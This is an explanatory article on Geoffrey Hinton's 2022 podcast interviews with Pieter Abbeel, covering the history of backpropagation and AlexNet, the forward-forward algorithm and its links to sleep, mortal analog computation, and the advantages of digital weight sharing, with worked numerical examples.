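# Geoffrey Hinton on The Robot Brains Podcast with Pieter Abbeel (2022)

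## The two interviews and the history they recount

In June 2022 the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel published two interviews on The Robot Brains Podcast with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI. The first, *Geoff Hinton on revolutionizing artificial intelligence... again*, came out on 1 June and runs 83 minutes. The second, *Twitter Q&A with Geoff Hinton*, came out a week later and consists of 44 minutes of answers to listeners' questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost six months after the second interview.

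Hinton was 74 and still at Google. The biography in Vision Sciences Society's *2022 Keynote* (2022) lists him as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, an engineering fellow at Google and chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI centre he co-founded. The biography accompanied a talk scheduled for the day the long episode appeared. In 2018 Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Pieter Abbeel* describes Abbeel as a Berkeley professor and head of the university's robot learning lab. He had also co-founded Covariant, a company that makes AI for warehouse robots.

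The long episode opens with half an hour on how the brain might learn. About 25 minutes of history follow, covering the image-recognition program AlexNet, Hinton's move to Google, the auction of his company, and his early years in psychology and carpentry. The last half-hour is about computers that people would grow rather than manufacture, the function of sleep, and a method for drawing maps of data. Listeners' questions covered a wider range, from the link between mania and genius to whether Hinton worried about AI becoming too successful.

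Neither conversation has an open transcript, since the podcast app Metacast offers transcripts only inside the app. The public record consists of show notes, with a timed chapter list for the first episode and eight sample questions for the second. These list subjects that came up but not what Hinton said about them. Neither list includes the forward-forward algorithm, the learning method he presented that winter. Hinton has told much of the same history in other interviews, three of which have public transcripts. The closest in time is Theory and Practice's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), an episode that Google's AI group and its venture fund GV released seven weeks earlier.

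### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the network learns by changing these weights. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. In a program that sorts photographs, the first units hold the brightness of the pixels and the last ones stand for answers such as "dog" or "cat", with layers of "hidden" units in between. Nobody writes rules for telling a dog from a cat. The weights start out random, so the program's first answers are useless.

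Gradient descent improves them. In Theory and Practice, Hinton describes it roughly as taking a few examples, working out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would make the answers better and by how much, changing it in proportion, and repeating. Choosing the examples at random makes the procedure "stochastic".

If a connection has a weight of 0.5 and receives the number 2, its output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the right answer was 3, the squared error, a common measure, is (1 − 3)² = 4. Raising the weight to 0.51 raises the output to 1.02 and lowers the error to about 3.92. The error falls by about 0.08 as the weight rises by 0.01, or about eight times as fast. That slope, −8, is the gradient. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, by a small fraction of the gradient's size. If the fraction is a twentieth, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output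 becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. The next step raises the weight to 1.14, and further steps bring it closer to 1.5, where the error is zero.

Nudging works for one weight but is impractical for millions, because each would need its own trial run. Backpropagation gets all the slopes at once by working backward from the output, layer by layer. Suppose the unit in the example passed its result through a second connection with a weight of 3. Any change in the unit's result would then be tripled at the final output. So the slope for the first weight would be the slope of the error at the output, times 3 for the second connection, times the input of 2. Where a unit feeds several others, the program adds the contributions from all the paths. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give the slope for every weight.

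Hinton called it a "blind act of faith" to expect such a procedure to work. The standard objection was that it would get stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that any small change makes worse, even though much better settings exist. In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh's history of AI, he complained that people repeated this for years without checking whether a trained network had really stopped at one. He says large networks mostly slow down at saddle points, where some small change to the weights would still reduce the error.

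### Psychology, carpentry and the decades of logic

The podcast's chapter on psychology and carpentry lasts ten minutes. Hinton tells the same story as a run of disappointments in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, an interview recorded after he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. A school friend got him interested in how the brain stores memories in about 1966. He took physiology at university hoping to learn how the brain works, but the course taught him how a signal travels along a nerve fibre. Philosophy helped even less, and psychology was "completely hopeless". He became a carpenter, and after about nine months he met another carpenter so much better than he was that academic life looked easier.

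The story omits another job Hinton held before his doctorate. He told the University of Edinburgh that he had also worked as a research assistant on a study of how small children acquire language. The team fitted children with radio microphones at home and collected about a sixth of a million utterances, which nobody then knew how to analyse. That job explains more about his later work than the carpentry does, because when he arrived in Edinburgh in 1972 to start a doctorate in AI, he planned to build a network that would learn language with no built-in grammar.

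At the time, most AI researchers, especially in Britain, believed in symbolic AI, in which a program reasons by applying explicit, logic-like rules to symbols. Terry Winograd had just shown what this approach could do with a program that followed typed English instructions to move simulated blocks. Hinton's supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had been working on neural networks but gave them up at about the time Hinton arrived. Hinton remembers their meetings as mostly arguments, some of them shouted, in which he kept asking for another six months to make his approach work.

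His fellow students also had a mathematical argument about networks with one layer of adjustable weights, from *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. In the best-known example, a unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when they are the same. It answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is above some threshold. If the weights are *a* and *b*, the two "same" cases give sums of 0 and *a* + *b*, and the two "different" cases give *a* and *b*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b*, so the sums in the first pair cannot both be above the threshold while those in the second are both at or below it. No choice of weights therefore works. A hidden layer solves the problem. One hidden unit detects "both on", another detects "both off", and the output unit answers yes to either. But nobody in the field had a good way to train the hidden units.

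In Theory and Practice, Hinton says that Minsky and Papert never explicitly dismissed deeper networks but implied that such networks led nowhere. Their book went a little further than he remembers. In it, they stated an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers was sterile, though they also called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment. Hinton is right that they did not prove the extension was sterile.

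The hostility did not last through Hinton's whole doctorate. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview, Longuet-Higgins spent five years trying to talk him out of neural networks. But in the fuller University of Edinburgh account, the group moved to Sussex after two years, and a more sympathetic colleague, Steve Isard, in effect took over as adviser. Isard suggested starting with something easier than language, such as handwritten characters, which Hinton then worked on for many years.

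### The 1986 paper

His prospects changed when he took a research post in San Diego, where the psychologists Don Norman and David Rumelhart thought neural networks were worth considering. After Britain, this felt to him like a liberation. He then joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and in 1986 he, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in *Nature*.

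Hinton does not claim to have invented backpropagation, though people often credit him with it. "We didn't invent it", he told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, explaining that several groups had found it and that he and his colleagues showed it could learn useful representations. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed it for neural networks by the early 1980s.

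Hinton's own example in the paper used two family trees, one English and one Italian. He broke them into statements of three parts (a person, a relationship, a second person) and trained a network to predict the third part from the first two. Each person was a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. After training, some hidden units responded to nationality, others to generation or to the branch of the family. The network had learned these features because they helped it predict, whereas in symbolic AI people had to put such features in by hand.

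Even so, Hinton was not yet committed to backpropagation. He was to be named as a co-author of the two-volume work on neural networks that Rumelhart and James McClelland published that year, but he withdrew at the last minute. He thought Boltzmann machines, another kind of network he had helped devise, were a much better idea, and he saw no point in putting his name to a book mainly about backpropagation. He now calls the withdrawal a mistake.

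The paper did not win the argument either. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, and through the 1990s neural networks lost ground again, this time to a statistical method called the support vector machine. It compares a new image with a selected set of training images, using a fixed measure of similarity, and learns only how much each comparison should count. Hinton considered that its weakness, because it has one level of learning and a person must choose the measure. But it worked very well on small problems, and he admits he doubted his networks would ever compete there. He says they edged ahead on a standard test of handwritten digits in about 2005.

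### AlexNet

The show notes for the long episode present 2012 as the year everything changed, after decades of "relative obscurity". Hinton's own account starts a little earlier. He told the University of Edinburgh that in 2009 his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed beat the existing technology at the first stage of speech recognition, and that by 2012 Google had built the method into Android phones. However, the gain in accuracy was small and did not convince the rest of the field.

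The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest. Entrants in 2012 had about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Their programs then made five guesses about each new picture, and a picture counted as an error if all five were wrong. AlexNet, the entry by Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

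*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which the three published that year, reports both figures and explains most of the gap. The runner-up's program described each picture using features that people had designed, and learned only how to weigh them. AlexNet learned the features as well, in eight layers with some 60 million weights, all trained by backpropagation. A network of that size needs a lot of data, which ImageNet supplied, and a lot of arithmetic, which Krizhevsky ran for five to six days on two graphics cards built for video games. The team also used units that are quick to train, and switched off half the units at random in some layers during training so that the network could not simply memorise the pictures. The winning score came from averaging several networks, but a single one made errors on about 18% of a separate set of test pictures, which would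 still have won easily.

Little of this was new in principle. Around 1990, LeCun had developed the basic design, in which the same small pattern detectors scan the whole image, and a Swiss group had already won smaller image contests with such networks on graphics cards. ImageNet was far bigger and more varied, which made the result hard to dismiss. But the result was about naming objects, and in a 2015 talk that On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* replays, Li still said that the most advanced machines struggled to describe a picture as a three-year-old can.

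The show notes credit the breakthrough to "Hinton and his students", while Hinton says the two students developed AlexNet with his help. He also likes to tell how Krizhevsky trained it in a bedroom at his parents' house. TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a 2025 conversation between Hinton and Google's chief scientist, includes the line "We paid for the GPU boards but his parents paid for the electricity". The AlexNet paper confirms the two graphics cards, but Hinton is the only source for the bedroom.

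### The auction and Google

The Chinese technology company Baidu soon offered Hinton $12 million, according to Technology Times, which introduces an extract from *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the field by the reporter Cade Metz. Hinton wondered whether he could get more. On the advice of a Toronto lawyer, he set up a company, DNNresearch, which had no product and no staff except himself, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. According to the TeamDay summary, Hinton explained that buyers pay for companies from a different budget than salaries, one about ten times as large.

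Hinton held the auction in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during the main annual conference on neural networks, and took bids by email. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton* reports that Google paid $44 million and dates the purchase to March 2013. According to Metz, Hinton stopped the auction at that figure while Baidu was still bidding, because he wanted to work at Google.

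The sale was public at the time, but Google did not announce a price. The $44 million figure and the scenes in the hotel come from Metz's reporting, which drew on interviews with the people involved, including Hinton. That makes it better evidence than a single recollection, though it is hardly independent of Hinton's. The auction takes up about four minutes of the podcast, and the show notes link to a separate account.

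Hinton worked half-time at Google from 2013 and was still there when Abbeel interviewed him in 2022. That April, the hosts of Theory and Practice suggested that he cared more about how the brain works than about getting computers to classify things, and had become good at the latter more or less by accident. Hinton agreed. He said the learning algorithms were good engineering and that he was very pleased to have them as a side effect.

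## Learning without backpropagation: local objectives, sleep and negative data

Nearly all the algorithms that Hinton called a side effect rely on backpropagation, which he does not think the brain uses. The Robot Brains Podcast lists this difference first among the long episode's themes and the purpose of sleep second. The two are connected because Hinton's main alternative to backpropagation needs a second phase of learning, which he suspects sleep provides.

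### Does the brain use backpropagation?

Hinton's case that the brain does not use backpropagation has three premises. The first concerns the error signal. Backpropagation uses the same weights in both directions, but a connection between two neurons mostly passes signals in one direction, so a brain would need separate feedback connections whose strengths matched the forward ones. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has many feedback connections, but Hinton writes in his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm that there is "no convincing evidence" that it uses them to send error derivatives, the slopes that backpropagation calculates. TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022), which quotes the paper at length, adds that signals in the visual system travel in loops through several areas instead of retracing their path.

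The second premise is that the brain stores each neuron's activity from the forward pass until the error arrives. Backpropagation requires this because the slope for a weight depends on the number that came in through that connection. Hinton sees no convincing evidence for this premise either.

The third is that sensory input never pauses, but backpropagation has to interrupt the flow of data to run its backward pass. Hinton gave an example in a December 2022 interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he is an investor. If pictures arrive as fast as in a video, there is no time to stop and run the network backwards.

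Hinton also co-wrote the best-known reply, *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), with Timothy Lillicrap and three others. They accept that the cortex is unlikely to run backpropagation exactly, but argue that it could approximate it. In their proposal, feedback changes neurons' activity, and the size of the change serves as the error signal. If a neuron fires 10 times a second on its own and feedback pushes it to 12, the difference of 2 indicates that more activity would have helped, and the neuron's incoming connections can adjust accordingly. The feedback connections may not need to match the forward ones in strength, since Lillicrap and other colleagues showed in 2016 that some networks learn well even when the feedback weights are random and fixed.

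This considerably weakens the first premise. It weakens the other two less, because the neuron still has to distinguish its activity before the feedback from its activity afterwards while new input keeps arriving. By 2022 Hinton was calling backpropagation implausible as a model of the cortex "despite considerable effort", some of it his own, to find a way for real neurons to do it. The question remains open because the first two premises rest on a lack of evidence and nobody has observed the approximate version in a brain.

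### Local objectives

If error signals cannot travel back from the output, each part of the network needs a local objective function, a measure of success that a layer or small group of neurons can compute and improve on its own. The chapter list in New Savanna's *The Robot Brains Podcast* (2022) includes a section on why these objectives need to be "unsupervised", meaning that they do not depend on anyone supplying the right answers, which nobody does for most of what a child sees.

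The next chapter title is "Mass auto-encoders", almost certainly a mishearing of "masked autoencoders". To train one, a program hides most of a picture and has the network fill in the missing parts. The picture supplies the answers, so the method is unsupervised. It is not local, though, because backpropagation still carries the errors through the whole network. A local version might have each small group of neurons predict what its neighbours are doing. But if every group's activity stays constant, every prediction is perfect and the network has learned nothing, so the objective must also penalize such useless solutions.

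Two further chapters, totaling more than eleven minutes, deal with spiking neurons. Real neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and a neuron produces a spike only when its input reaches a threshold. The slope of the output with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so backpropagation has no useful gradient to work with. Engineers usually get round this by treating the jump as a smooth ramp. The exact timing of spikes could also carry information that a single number for a unit's activity leaves out.

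### Boltzmann machines and sleep

In the early 1980s Hinton and Terry Sejnowski devised the Boltzmann machine, a network with the kind of counterweight that a local objective needs. Its units are either on or off. They switch at random, but a unit is more likely to be on when others connected to it by positive weights are on. Data can set the "visible" units, and the rest are hidden.

Learning has two phases. In the positive phase, data hold the visible units fixed while the hidden ones keep switching until their overall pattern of activity settles. The program counts how often the two units at the ends of each connection are on together. In the negative phase, the whole network runs freely, producing patterns of its own, and the program counts again. The rule is then:

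change in weight = learning rate × (share of time on together with data − share of time on together when running freely)

If two units are on together 60% of the time when the network is shown data and 45% of the time when it generates its own patterns, the weight between them rises by 0.15 times the learning rate. Learning stops when the network's patterns have the same statistics as the data, because the two percentages are then equal. Each weight change depends only on the two units the weight connects, yet the rule makes the whole network a better model of the data.

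Without the negative phase, no weight could ever fall, and the units would end up on nearly all the time whatever the data. The deeper reason for this phase is that the probabilities the machine assigns to all possible patterns must add up to one, so it can make real data more likely only by making other patterns less likely. In the negative phase the network runs freely and produces the patterns that it currently makes too probable. Learning can be slow, because a large network can take a very long time to settle in both phases.

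Hinton told Radical Ventures that ideas about what the brain does in sleep had inspired this work. In 1983 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Graeme Mitchison proposed that dream sleep weakens unwanted patterns that build up in the brain. As Hinton summarizes it, people dream to get rid of things they tend to believe but shouldn't. He thinks this explains why people forget their dreams.

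That is a neat explanation of an odd fact, but it is not strong evidence. Many sleep researchers think the sleeping brain strengthens useful memories by replaying the day's events, which would be more like extra positive data. Sleep also has different roles in Hinton's own algorithms. In the wake-sleep algorithm, which he and three colleagues published in 1995, the connections that interpret sensory input learn during the sleep phase from examples the network generates. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) describes both phases and advises caution about what they could mean in a living organism.

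### The forward-forward algorithm

Nearly eight minutes of the long episode are about the need for negative data. Six months later, at the main annual conference on neural networks, Hinton presented a method that still contrasts real data with negative data but does without the slow settling. In his abstract for the talk, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hinton, 2022), he answers the three premises in turn, saying that the neurons do not have to propagate derivatives or remember activities and that the input never has to stop.

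The algorithm replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real and one on negative data. Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describe the steps, drawing on Hinton's paper and code. Each layer computes its activities in the usual way, with negative totals set to zero. It then adds up the squares of the activities to get its "goodness", *G*. The logistic function turns the difference between *G* and a threshold *θ* into a probability that the data are real:

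*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*θ* − *G*))

When *G* equals the threshold, *p* is one half. The layer changes its weights to raise *p* on real data and lower it on negative data. It still uses gradient descent, but the gradients depend only on the layer's own inputs and activities.

*Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) gives a reason for using squares by relating them to a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the activities are with real data and with negative data. If each activity varies independently around zero in a bell curve, and the curve is wider for real data, the ratio depends only on the sum of the squares.

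Hinton's code sets a layer's threshold to its number of units, so a layer of two units has a threshold of 2. Suppose its input is a real example made up of the numbers 0.6 and 0.8. The first unit has weights of 2 and 0, so its activity is 1.2. The second has weights of −0.5 and 1, so its activity is 0.5. The goodness is 1.2² + 0.5² = 1.69 and *p* is about 0.42, which is too low for real data. Each weight changes by 2 × learning rate × (1 − *p*) × the weight's input × the unit's activity. After one update with a learning rate of 0.1, the goodness rises to 2.10 and *p* to 0.53.

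The next input is a negative example, 0.8 and 0.6. Its goodness is 3.07 and *p* is 0.74, which is too high. The same rule applies with −*p* in place of (1 − *p*), and one step lowers the goodness to 2.22. Because the two inputs are similar, this step also lowers the real example's goodness to 1.46, below its starting value. But the negative example's goodness is now 0.76 higher than the real one's, down from 0.91 higher before any learning. More steps of both kinds would close the gap and then reverse it.

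Before passing its activities on, the layer divides them by their overall length, the square root of the goodness. At the start of the example, 1.2 and 0.5 have a length of 1.3 and become 0.92 and 0.38. If both activities were twice as large, the goodness would be four times as high, but the next layer would receive the same numbers. Without this step, the next layer could tell real from negative data by length alone and would not need to learn anything new.

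Hinton made negative data in several ways. For handwritten digits, he used the first ten pixels of each picture as a code for its label, and gave the negative copies a wrong label. Positive and negative copies differ only in the label, so the layers have to learn which features of the picture go with each label. To classify a new picture, the program can try all ten labels and choose the one with the highest goodness, which takes ten passes.

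He also made negative data without labels by combining two digits. The program blurs a random pattern of dots several times and turns it back into pure black and white, which leaves large patches. It then takes one digit's pixels where the pattern is black and the other's where it is white. According to cybertronai's *Forward-Forward*, part of a catalogue of small replications, the purpose is to make the network learn about whole shapes, since the strokes look normal close up but do not form a digit.

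On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton's method did about as well as backpropagation but learned more slowly. TechTalks reports an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the training data, while backpropagation needed about 20 passes for a similar result. With the combined digits, the error was 1.37%, according to cybertronai. Its replication, which used layers half as wide and half the training, had an error of 5.21%.

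The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. cybertronai's *Forward-Forward on CIFAR-10 with locally-connected layers* gives Hinton's error rates as 41–46%, compared with 37–39% for backpropagation on similar networks. Both methods did poorly, partly because Hinton did not use AlexNet's shared detectors. He considers it implausible that neurons in different parts of the brain share weights. He also let each layer receive signals from the layer above, since in the basic version later layers cannot influence what earlier ones learn.

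Hinton wrote that the method generalised slightly worse than backpropagation on several toy problems and was unlikely to replace it where power consumption did not matter. He thought it might be better as a model of the cortex and on very low-power hardware.

### Learning by day and by night

As a model of the cortex, the algorithm has a problem with timing. In Hinton's main experiments, the network learned from real and negative data together, but a brain that used sleep for its negative data would have to learn from real data all day and from negative data all night.

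Hinton told Radical Ventures that the negative data could go through the network while it was "asleep". He was much less confident in his paper. In an early draft, he reported that a network could make many updates on real data, followed by many on negative data it had generated itself, with very little loss of performance. In the version he posted at the end of December 2022, he said he had been unable to replicate this and suspected a bug. With squared activities as the goodness, alternating between thousands of updates of each kind worked only if the learning rate was very low and each update was heavily averaged with earlier ones. He wrote that whether the two phases can be separated is probably the most important outstanding question about the algorithm as a biological model.

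The idea that a network can supply its own negative data has held up better. Hinton trained a network to predict the next character in Aesop's fables, using its own generated text as negative data, and reported that this worked nearly as well as negative data based on the real text. In cybertronai's *Forward-Forward* replication, a much smaller network predicted 34% of characters correctly with self-generated negative data and 53% with negative data based on the real text. Always guessing a space would have scored about 20%. These results don't show that a network could leave all of its negative data for a separate sleep phase.

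Lică and Dinucu-Jianu (2023), in *Sleep Deprivation in the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, tested separating the real data from the negative data. Their network classified 97.7% of MNIST digits correctly when it trained on both together. Accuracy fell to 89% when the network alternated between one batch of real data and one batch with wrong labels, to 35% when it alternated every 16 batches, and to 9%, no better than guessing, when it alternated every 128. Each batch held 512 pictures, so 128 batches is slightly more than one pass through the training set. Negative data made by combining two digits raised accuracy to 74% at 16 batches, but accuracy still fell to 11% at 128.

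They also tried a version of sleep deprivation, with up to 16 batches of real data for each batch of negative data. Accuracy on MNIST with combined digits fell from 88% to 10%. The results with wrong labels were erratic: 10% with two real batches, 9% with four and 73% with eight. The comparison with people is loose, since someone who has missed a night's sleep may be slow and forgetful but can still recognise digits.

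In *Minimizing the Effect of Sleep Deprivation in the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Datta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies: different responses for the units, thresholds that rise from layer to layer, more balanced periods in alternate rounds of training, and an objective loosely modelled on caffeine. With 16 real batches for each negative one, they report accuracy gains of between 2% and 62%. These changes make the algorithm more tolerant of an imbalance, but 16 batches is far fewer than the thousands of updates Hinton asked about, so his question remains unanswered.

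### How far the method has scaled

Engineers have made more progress on accuracy. In 2023 Scodellaro and colleagues adapted the method to networks like AlexNet. A label in one corner would be out of range of the small detectors at most positions, so the team spread it across the whole image as a faint wave pattern. Their network reached 99.16% accuracy on MNIST, about the same as one trained by backpropagation, but it used 128 detectors per layer, while the backpropagation network needed only 16.

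Deeper networks were harder to train, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeeperForward*, traced part of the problem to units whose activity is always zero. The rule in the worked example multiplies by the unit's activity, so these units can never recover. They changed the goodness and the normalisation, and trained networks of 17 layers. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, took account of where in the picture the activity occurs instead of adding it all into one number.

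In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built an even stronger version and compared it with backpropagation on the same basic network. The table gives the accuracy figures from that comparison for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's original, 2022 | about 59% | not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | 88.7% | 53.1% |
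| Gong and colleagues | 90.6% | 65.4% |
| Chen | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Backpropagation on Chen's network | 93.7% | 73.2% |

Most of the original gap has therefore closed, but backpropagation is still ahead, and its lead grows with the number of categories. In Chen's test on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory, forward-forward learning also used more memory than backpropagation, although it should use less because a layer can learn immediately and discard its activities. The forward-forward network used 7.9 GB and processed 138 images a second, while backpropagation with each batch split in two used 4.2 GB and processed 157.

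Gong and colleagues also describe their work as the first successful forward-forward training on ImageNet. Allowed five guesses, their network was right 75.2% of the time, clearly worse than a single AlexNet in 2012 and only slightly better than the runner-up in that year's ImageNet competition. In *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026), Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu reached about 73% accuracy with a single guess on a subset of 100 ImageNet categories, where Chen reached only 49.4%.

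The gains have come partly from moving away from Hinton's original idea. In Chen's image networks, each layer makes its own guess at the category and learns from the correct label. Raising the score of the right category lowers the others in the same step, so the network needs no separate negative data and no sleep phase. The versions that classify photographs best therefore provide little evidence about sleep. Chen suggests that several of the improvements partly replace the signal that backpropagation sends between layers, an interpretation that fits the pattern of results.

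Backpropagation remains the dominant way to train both image and language models, according to *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026), which proposes improvements to the forward-forward alternative. No company has announced a leading model trained without backpropagation.

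## Computers that are grown rather than manufactured

Hinton had a new kind of low-power computer in mind for forward-forward learning. The show notes for the long episode list "why it's better to grow our computers than manufacture them" among its themes. He had already explained the idea on Theory and Practice, with the example of a toaster that can talk with its owner about the kind of bread and how long it has been in the fridge. The toaster would need a chip that costs $2, runs on a few watts and has abilities like those of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Hinton did not think the current approach to hardware would ever produce one.

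### Hardware that differs from chip to chip

A digital chip stores each weight as a string of ones and zeros, and to multiply two 16-bit numbers it has to switch many transistors fully on or off. An analog chip can instead store the weight as the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it, and apply the input as a voltage. The resulting current is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 volts and conductances of 2 and 1 microsiemens, the currents are 0.4 and 0.3 microamps. The wire carries 0.7 microamps, which is the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network computes.

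The drawback is that conductances vary from chip to chip. If they come out at 1.8 and 0.9 on the next chip, the same inputs give 0.63, and such errors can build up over many layers. Manufacturers can reduce the variation with more exact and more expensive fabrication, but Hinton proposed accepting it. People would grow the hardware, and each machine would learn to use whatever components it had. He compared these machines to plants raised in identical pots, whose root balls all have the same outer shape but differ in every detail. He did not describe a material or a process for growing the machines.

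Backpropagation is a poor fit for such hardware because, as Hinton told Radical Ventures, it relies on a perfect model of the forward pass. If a program is written as if a connection multiplies by 3, but the component really multiplies by 2.6, every slope the program calculates through that connection will be about 15% too large. A deep network has many such connections in a row. Forward-forward learning avoids this problem because it sends no slopes back from layer to layer.

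Hinton also wanted hardware that computes with weights where they are stored. Today's chips take a long time to fetch a weight from memory, so programs fetch it once and apply it to a whole batch of examples. Batching rules out what he calls fast weights, temporary changes that depend on what the network has just seen, because each example would then need different weights. He estimated that giving up batches would make programs about ten times slower. Brains adapt their connections on many timescales, and Hinton thinks fast weights could give a network a much larger short-term memory.

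In December 2022, ArnoldIT's *Mortal Computation* quoted Hinton as predicting a completely different type of computer, but "not for a few years".

### Mortal computation

If an ordinary computer breaks, its owner can load the same program or weights onto another one. Hinton calls such software immortal. He uses "mortal computation", the subject of the last part of his forward-forward paper, for the opposite case, in which what a machine has learned works only on the hardware that learned it and is lost when that hardware dies. Benzon (2022) quotes Hinton's remark that computer scientists really don't like this idea, because it attacks one of their foundational principles, the separation of software from hardware.

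They also dislike it for a practical reason, which is that nobody could write a program once and send it to a billion mortal computers. Each would need its own training, and Hinton told Radical Ventures that this would be like having a billion toddlers. For the same reason, he calls the idea that people might upload themselves to a computer nonsense. A copy of a brain's connection strengths would be useless without the exact wiring, the time delays, the behaviour of every neuron and even the chemicals in the local blood supply.

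A mortal computer can teach another through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. The two need not have any weights or hardware in common. Suppose an old machine looks at a photograph and gives 90% to "dog", 9% to "cat" and 1% to "car", while a young one gives 70%, 15% and 15%. With the usual measure of error, the training signal for each answer is the target minus the current figure, so the young machine gets +20 for "dog", −6 for "cat" and −14 for "car". With only the correct label, the signals would be +30, −15 and −15, which treat the cat and the car as equally wrong. The old machine's answer also shows that this dog looks a bit like a cat. With 1,000 categories, a label carries about 10 bits of information, while the full answer contains 999 independent numbers.

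Even so, teaching takes a great many examples, and the student ends up with only an approximation. In the LessWrong post *Hinton*, the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) thinks Hinton overestimates the barrier to copying. Engineers could scan a chip, use the scan to set up a similar one, and then correct the differences with distillation. The copy would be inexact, but it might be good enough. This is a fair objection to the word "impossible", though each chip would still have to be copied slowly and individually, whereas digital weights can be copied with one command. A commenter on the post doubted that mortal chips would have many uses unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because the ability to duplicate a trained model is so valuable.

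### What the analog project taught Hinton

Hinton came to a similar view of duplication. He has since said that his research at Google changed his mind about the dangers of AI. While trying to design analog language models that would use much less power, he began to fully appreciate the advantage of being digital.

He had known all along that digital models could be copied. In April 2022 he told Theory and Practice that this was great for things like banking, where nobody wants mistakes. He later added that copies can learn together. The argument was complete by 25 May 2023, the date of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), which carries the abstract of a lecture he gave in Cambridge. These dates fit his account, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the analog project and how much from the chatbots released in the same months.

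Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract from that November, gives the reasoning in a few sentences. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Digital hardware needs a lot of energy and precise fabrication, but any number of machines can run exactly the same model.
2. The copies can look at different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.
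3. Analog machines can pass on knowledge only when a younger one mimics an older one, which is slow.
4. Digital machines can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

Therefore, large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

### A trillion weights against a sentence

Suppose three copies of a model read three different documents. For one particular weight, they calculate changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. Every copy then applies the average, +0.02, so all three remain identical. The slope of an average error is the average of the slopes, so the result is the same as if one model had read all three documents before changing its weights. A thousand copies can therefore process a thousand times as much data in about the same time, apart from the time they spend communicating. Two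 people can't do this, because a given connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in the other.

In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share. He puts a spoken sentence at roughly a hundred bits. One exchange is then equivalent to

10¹² ÷ 10² = 10¹⁰ sentences,

or ten billion. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds without ever stopping would need about 1,600 years to get through them.

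The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because it counts the bits sent and not the knowledge gained. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues found that 99.9% of what copies exchange in this kind of training is redundant, and they compressed it by up to 600 times without losing accuracy. A sentence can also convey more than its hundred bits suggest, because the listener already knows so much. But even after a 600-fold cut, each exchange carries as many bits as about 17 million sentences, which would take more than two and a half years of non-stop talking, and a training run involves many thousands of exchanges. Hinton's exact ratio is doubtful, but the machines' advantage is still very large.

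His fourth premise has a bigger gap. It compares backpropagation only with methods that researchers have found for analog hardware, but his conclusion is about biology. The brain could use a much better method that no one has discovered.

### Counting connections

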